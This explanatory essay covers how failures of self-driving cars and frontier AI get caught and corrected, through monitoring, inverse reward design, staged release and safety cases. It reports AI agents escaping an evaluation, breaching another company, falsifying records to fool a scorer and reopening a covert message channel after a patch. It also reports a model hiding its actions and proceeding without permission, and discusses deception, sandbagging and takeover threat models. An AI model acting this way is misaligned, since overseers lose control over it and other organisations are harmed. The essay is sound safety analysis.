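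Narayanan and Kapoor extend this view to AI in general. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and adopting those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but products improve through use, and organisations take years to change how they work. In dangerous fields, regulators and the consequences of mistakes slow adoption further. People therefore have time to notice failures and correct them, as they did with electricity and other earlier technologies.

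Cars are one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples. They describe Waymo as the leader in safety, cautious and open about its record. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence, and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving division, and Tesla faces lawsuits and investigations. Narayanan and Kapoor think better safety helped cause commercial success, with some help from regulators who could revoke a licence. This is plausible for Cruise, but four companies are a small sample, and Waymo also had Alphabet's money and an early start.

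They expect a similar filter to catch dangerous general systems. A robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might take this literally and ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned. A system has to behave sensibly in small matters before anyone trusts it with large ones. A dangerous system might pretend to behave well until it had more power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can investigate by examining the system's internals and using other AI systems to detect it.

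Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI. They also accept that correction has worked badly for social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm the recommendation algorithms cause and regulators have been slow to act. After a car crash, by contrast, people can usually tell what the car did. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others social media.

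Anthropic's incidents were more like social media in this respect, because the affected organisations that Anthropic contacted had not noticed them. A correction system that relies on victims to report harm would have missed these incidents.

The Hugging Face incident fits part of Narayanan and Kapoor's account. The main model failed a test before anyone relied on it, and OpenAI shut it down without ever releasing it. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the risks of AI come mainly from its use and not from its development, and here the harm happened during development, in a test that was supposed to catch dangerous systems.

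*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but argues that a technology can start slowly and still turn out very different from earlier ones. For example, we can learn little from the history of electricity about a technology that can look for ways around its own safety controls.

### The case that correction may come too late

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people will not be able to correct the most important failure. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing what went wrong. With a superintelligent AI, they can do this only before it can overpower them. After that, their methods have to work on the first try, even though the AI has options it never had during the tests.

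Yudkowsky and Soares compare this problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but conditions in space are different, and they can't repair it after launch. AI developers face a similarly unavoidable distribution shift, because no safe test can give an AI a real opportunity to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a capable AI with the wrong aims would look for flaws in its makers' precautions, as an attacker does in computer security.

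The argument holds only if an AI can overpower humanity, has aims its makers did not intend, and gets the opportunity to act on them before anyone notices. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that more research could show whether it is.

Another critic, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, accepted more of the argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to an earlier version. He agreed that people have to succeed on the first attempt at which failure would be catastrophic, but argued that they can learn useful things from experiments and smaller failures beforehand. For example, researchers can study deception in weak systems and use those systems to help make the next ones safer.

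Christiano's reply works only if the small failures have the same causes as the large one, and minor crashes help predict major ones under the same condition. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that an AI that intends to wait for a better opportunity will not produce such small failures. Critics can reply that AI systems have so far produced many of them. For example, OpenAI's agents discussed their plans openly in reasoning that investigators could read later.

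Cotra sees the July attack as a warning that people may not get again. She thinks it was more than halfway from the cheating AI systems were known for six months earlier to a full takeover that starts inside an AI company. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly in such a company. The "halfway" judgement is hard to check because nobody has a scale for measuring it. Her other point is easier to assess. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not people, yet they falsified parts of about 7% of the records the investigators examined. Agents that wanted to deceive the investigators might have hidden much more.

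The attack also showed that a correction can fail within days. On 5 July, OpenAI took its compromised software service offline, and over the next day it blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July, agents had found another way to exchange messages through the same service. Waymo does not face this problem when it changes how its cars respond to floods, because floods do not adapt to the change.

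Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* credits the great improvement in air safety partly to the NTSB's careful study of each accident. METR called for similar independent investigations of AI incidents after the Hugging Face attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. An airliner design stays in service for decades, so a lesson that takes a year to learn is still useful. An AI company, however, may have replaced its model by the time investigators explain what it did. The investigators would then have to show that their explanation also applies to the new model.

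Both sides can find support in the events of 2026. The agents failed visibly before anyone had given them control of anything important, as Narayanan, Kapoor and Christiano would expect. But a visible failure helps only if people act on it, and OpenAI did not stop the evaluations until about eight weeks after one of its teams first saw agents using the message board.

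## Ways to limit harm from situations nobody foresaw

Developers can't plan for a situation that none of them has imagined, but they can limit the harm a system does when it meets one. The methods for doing this don't need a complete list of possible situations. Each relies instead on an assumption, such as that the system can tell when it is somewhere unfamiliar, and fails when that assumption is false.

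### Restricting where a system may operate

An operational design domain protects people only if something stops the system from operating outside it. When the operator can't check a condition in advance, the system has to detect that it has left the domain and then reach safety in conditions it wasn't designed for.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which one of these steps went wrong. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over in places where they partly blocked traffic, including near a ramp. Other cars drove through emergency scenes and into fallen power lines, apparently without recognising the danger. Better detection would help these cars but not the Austin cars, which needed better places to stop. Tandon and colleagues want cars to follow spoken instructions and gestures from police officers and road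 workers. A person at the scene can understand a situation that no designer anticipated. The car must still be able to tell an officer from a passer-by waving their arms.

For an AI agent, the closest equivalent is a technical barrier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has trained its frontier (most capable) models without live internet access since the Hugging Face attack. A barrier works even if the agent doesn't recognise that it has reached a boundary, but it fails if the agent can find a gap. OpenAI uses its strongest models to search for gaps, but this reveals only the gaps those models can find. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in October 2026.

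As a side effect of the restriction, a model trained only offline will face a distribution shift when customers connect it to the internet.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores how strange each input is and flags those that score above a threshold. A simple score is 1 minus the highest probability that an image classifier gives to any label. If the classifier gives an image of a cyclist a 96% probability of being "cyclist", the score is 0.04. If it gives an image of a kangaroo 45% for "pedestrian", 40% for "dog" and 15% for "cyclist", the score is 0.55. A threshold of 0.3 would flag the kangaroo but not the cyclist.

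Real scores overlap, so every threshold produces some errors. Suppose that a fleet's cameras record 100,000 objects in a day and 100 of them are of unfamiliar kinds. Three thresholds might give these results:

| Threshold | Unfamiliar objects caught | Unfamiliar objects missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Medium | 80 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Low | 95 | 5 | 5,000 |

At the low threshold, only 5% of familiar objects trigger a false alarm, but 98% of alarms are false because unfamiliar objects are so rare. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one catches 20 more objects and adds 900 false alarms, which is worthwhile if missing an object does more than 45 times as much harm as a false alarm. Moving from medium to low is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 270 times as much harm. Engineers can set a lower threshold if the car responds to an alarm by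 easing off the accelerator instead of braking hard, because each false alarm then does less harm.

Developers can measure the false-alarm rate before release because they have plenty of familiar inputs. They can measure the share of misses less reliably, because they can test only with unfamiliar objects that somebody has thought of. This score also misses a kangaroo if the classifier confidently labels it a pedestrian.

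Companies face the same trade-off when they monitor AI agents, although these monitors look for suspicious behaviour rather than unfamiliar inputs. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that looks for warning patterns in a model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to other models for review. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through this system, the alarm came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face.

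OpenAI expanded its monitoring system after the attack, so its engineers knew what it had to catch. A fairer test came in September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. One success doesn't show how often the monitor misses something, because the misses may go unnoticed. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, and staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

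### Treating a stated goal as evidence

A system that has detected something unfamiliar still has to decide what to do, and its instructions may not cover the case. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to make a robot cautious in such cases without listing them. The robot follows a *reward function*, a formula that scores its behaviour. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a formula that rewards reaching a target quickly and discourages crossing grass. She expects the robot to meet lawns and dirt paths, so she doesn't think about lava. A robot that follows her formula literally may drive into lava, because nothing in the formula penalises it.

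*Inverse reward design* treats the formula as evidence about what Alice wanted in the places she had in mind. It assumes that designers tend to choose formulas that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Let $\tilde w$ be the formula she wrote, $w^*$ her true goal and $\tilde M$ the training environment. Then

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U^*(\tilde w,\tilde M)]\big)$$

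where $U^*$ is how well the robot's behaviour under her formula serves her true goal, and *β* is larger for a more skilled designer. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the formula to her likely goals. The training environment contains no lava, so Alice would have been equally likely to write this formula whether she hated lava or didn't mind it. Her formula is therefore good evidence about grass and no evidence about lava.

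A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava can still take risks. Suppose a short route across lava scores 8 points plus the value of the lava, which is equally likely to be +10, 0 or −10, while a detour always scores 5. The short route averages 8 points, so a robot that maximises its average score will take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot compare the worst cases instead. In this example, those are −2 for the short route and 5 for the detour, so the robot would take the detour.

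They tested the method on small simulated maps. The training maps had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one, even when its only information about each square was a list of 50 numbers, none of which stood for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

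The method has a drawback, because a robot that avoids lava for this reason will also avoid a pot of gold that Alice forgot to mention. Comparing worst cases also requires a baseline, since points have no natural zero. If the baseline is staying still, a very uncertain robot will tend to stay where it is, which would be dangerous on a railway crossing. In a preliminary comparison, using the robot's typical behaviour in training as the baseline worked best. The robot also cannot infer Alice's true goal unless something close to it is among the goals it considers.

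Later researchers tried to reduce the uncertainty by asking the designer more questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the designer choose between possible reward functions, so the robot can learn about cases the first one did not settle. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combined such questions with cautious planning, but still tested the result on a 12-by-12 grid. Researchers have also applied related ideas to language models. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses Bayesian inference to check what objective a language model has learned, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) deals with uncertainty in rewards that developers derive from people's judgements of a model's answers. None of these papers shows that the original method would keep a general AI agent cautious.

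The July attack illustrates how much an agent's behavior depends on what it is uncertain about. OpenAI's agents were unsure how the scorer worked and treated the score as the goal. Under inverse reward design, an agent would treat the score as evidence of what the testers wanted, which is unlikely to include breaking into another company.

### Staged release and field monitoring

Staged release is meant to keep failures small, since some will happen anyway. A developer gives the system to a few users, watches for problems, fixes them and then widens access. OpenAI moves a system from research to use by its own employees and then to public release, with a safety review before each move.

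Internal testing revealed faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before they could harm customers, and the model did not reach the public. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking the user for permission.

A trial reveals common failures much better than rare ones. Suppose that customers use an AI agent 140,000 times during a two-week trial and would use it a million times a day after full release:

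| Failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in the trial | Failures after full release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 uses | 75% | 10 a day |
| 1 in 1 million uses | 13% | 1 a day |
| 1 in 10 million uses | 1.4% | 1 every 10 days |

These figures assume that someone notices every failure. If users notice and report only one in ten, the 75% falls to 13%. The developer therefore has to keep monitoring after the full release and look for failures that nobody reports. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI broadly reviewed its models' activity and, Singh reports, told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

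After people find a small failure, they need a correction that also prevents similar failures. OpenAI did this in July 2026 with a model that worked on long tasks. It built tests from real incidents and found that improving the model's results on them also made the model behave more safely in actual use. When OpenAI then replayed earlier incidents with new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. This is evidence that corrections can carry over to similar cases, although OpenAI was assessing its own work.

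As with crashes, correcting small failures prevents a large one only if both have the same cause. A small trial can't reproduce some causes, such as hundreds of agents working together. People also have to make the correction before the large failure happens, and the first failure must leave them able to do so. A company can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.

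OpenAI has long defended releasing models in steps. According to a passage quoted in *On OpenAI's safety and alignment philosophy*, real use helps the company understand threats, but the risks of some future models may be unacceptable even relative to their benefits. Even a small public trial of such models would be too risky.

Aviation is the usual model for learning from failures. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, explains that international rules direct air-accident investigators to prevent a recurrence rather than assign blame. That probably makes people more willing to report mistakes. Shahidi says aviation learned through accidents, and he urges AI companies to build a similar system before a catastrophe happens.

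### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. It starts with a claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on these roads at up to 40 mph". The argument breaks the claim into smaller ones and gives reasons why they are enough to support it. The evidence for the smaller claims may be test results, crash records or, for a small component, a formal proof.

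For flooded roads, one smaller claim might be that the car won't enter deep water. Engineers could argue that the car detects the water and then stops, but they would need evidence of both. If they tested only detection, it would be clear that they had no evidence the car stops, which is the step where Waymo's car failed in April 2026.

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, applies this approach to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires the developer to write a safety case and have independent assessors examine it, but doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a design. It also lists many hazards and common mistakes that the developer must consider. These lists are incomplete too, but they let each company benefit from what others have already thought of.

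A safety case can also record what its writers don't know. Suppose that a fleet meets an unusual event every 10,000 miles, and the Good–Turing estimate is that 6% of those events will be of a new kind. If the cars mishandled 5% of the new hazards in a secret test, the expected distance between mishandled new events is

$$\frac{10{,}000}{0.06\times0.05}\approx 3.3\ \text{million miles}$$

The 5% is the least reliable number here because the testers chose the hazards. An honest company would state it as an assumption in its safety case and name a measurement that could show it to be wrong. UL 4600 calls such measurements *safety performance indicators*. If the cars on the road mishandled 20% of new events, the safety argument would have failed even if nobody had been hurt yet, and the company would have to revise it or restrict the cars.

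Nolte and colleagues add that developers have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable by society's standards. Developers can include an estimate of that risk in a safety case, but engineers can't decide alone how much risk the public should accept.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies adopt safety cases, a practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, either voluntarily or under regulation. AISI, the British government's AI safety institute, wrote early sketches of safety cases in 2024, mainly to map uncertainties and open problems, and did not expect them to justify high confidence.

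The evidence in an AI safety case can depend partly on the honesty of the model being tested, a problem that cars don't have. In a hypothetical case set out by Anthropic, for example, the developers can't rule out that a model is able to deliberately underperform in tests of its abilities and undermine the monitoring.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, the kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposed measures include avoiding rewards for cheating, tracking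 whether models recognise tests, and keeping records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model.

The blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines but worried about their "enumeration pattern", in which a developer lists risks and answers each one. He doubted that completing the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. This objection is strong if the developer treats the list itself as the argument for safety. He also wanted companies to count an attempt at a forbidden action as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That would give them many more small failures to learn from.

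*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that the practices of frontier AI companies often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan want to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI.

Writing a safety case can still reveal an overlooked hazard. An expert quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* describes one in which one copy of a model turns against people, then persuades the other copies with the same argument that persuaded it. The expert says they were thinking about how to prevent this only because they had been considering how to make a comprehensive case.

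By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. In December, it proposed that all companies show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. It suggested measuring capability with a combination of *perplexity* and other tests. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text, and it rises and falls with the model's average loss. Because that loss is fairly predictable, developers would usually know in advance when a model would reach a threshold, but not which dangerous abilities it would have by then. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

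### Combining the methods

The methods address different kinds of surprise, so a developer can use several at once:

| Method | Surprise it addresses | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Situations outside the stated conditions | Nobody detects the boundary, or an agent gets past it |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Situations unlike the training data | Confident mistakes, or familiar things in a new arrangement |
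| Inverse reward design | A stated goal that leaves something out | The true goal is not among those considered |
| Staged release and monitoring | Unexpected responses that are fairly common | Rare, hidden or irreversible failures |
| Safety case | Gaps in the developers' reasoning | Hazards that neither the writers nor the reviewers consider |

OpenAI describes its protections as four layers, intended so that if one fails, the others can still limit the harm. If each layer missed one dangerous event in ten, and the layers failed independently, all four would miss only one in 10,000. But if 1% of dangerous events had a feature that defeated every layer, slightly more than one in 100 would get through. Making each layer better at catching the other 99% would hardly change that figure.

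Safety layers are likely to fail together when they rely on the same information, as the collision software and the fallback did in Cruise's taxi. AI models that monitor other AI models could have a similar weakness if the same developer trained them all on much the same data. The expert who described one copy persuading the others suggests using different models whose faults don't coincide. Developers would still have to check whether the faults differ, and they can test this only on the failures they know about.
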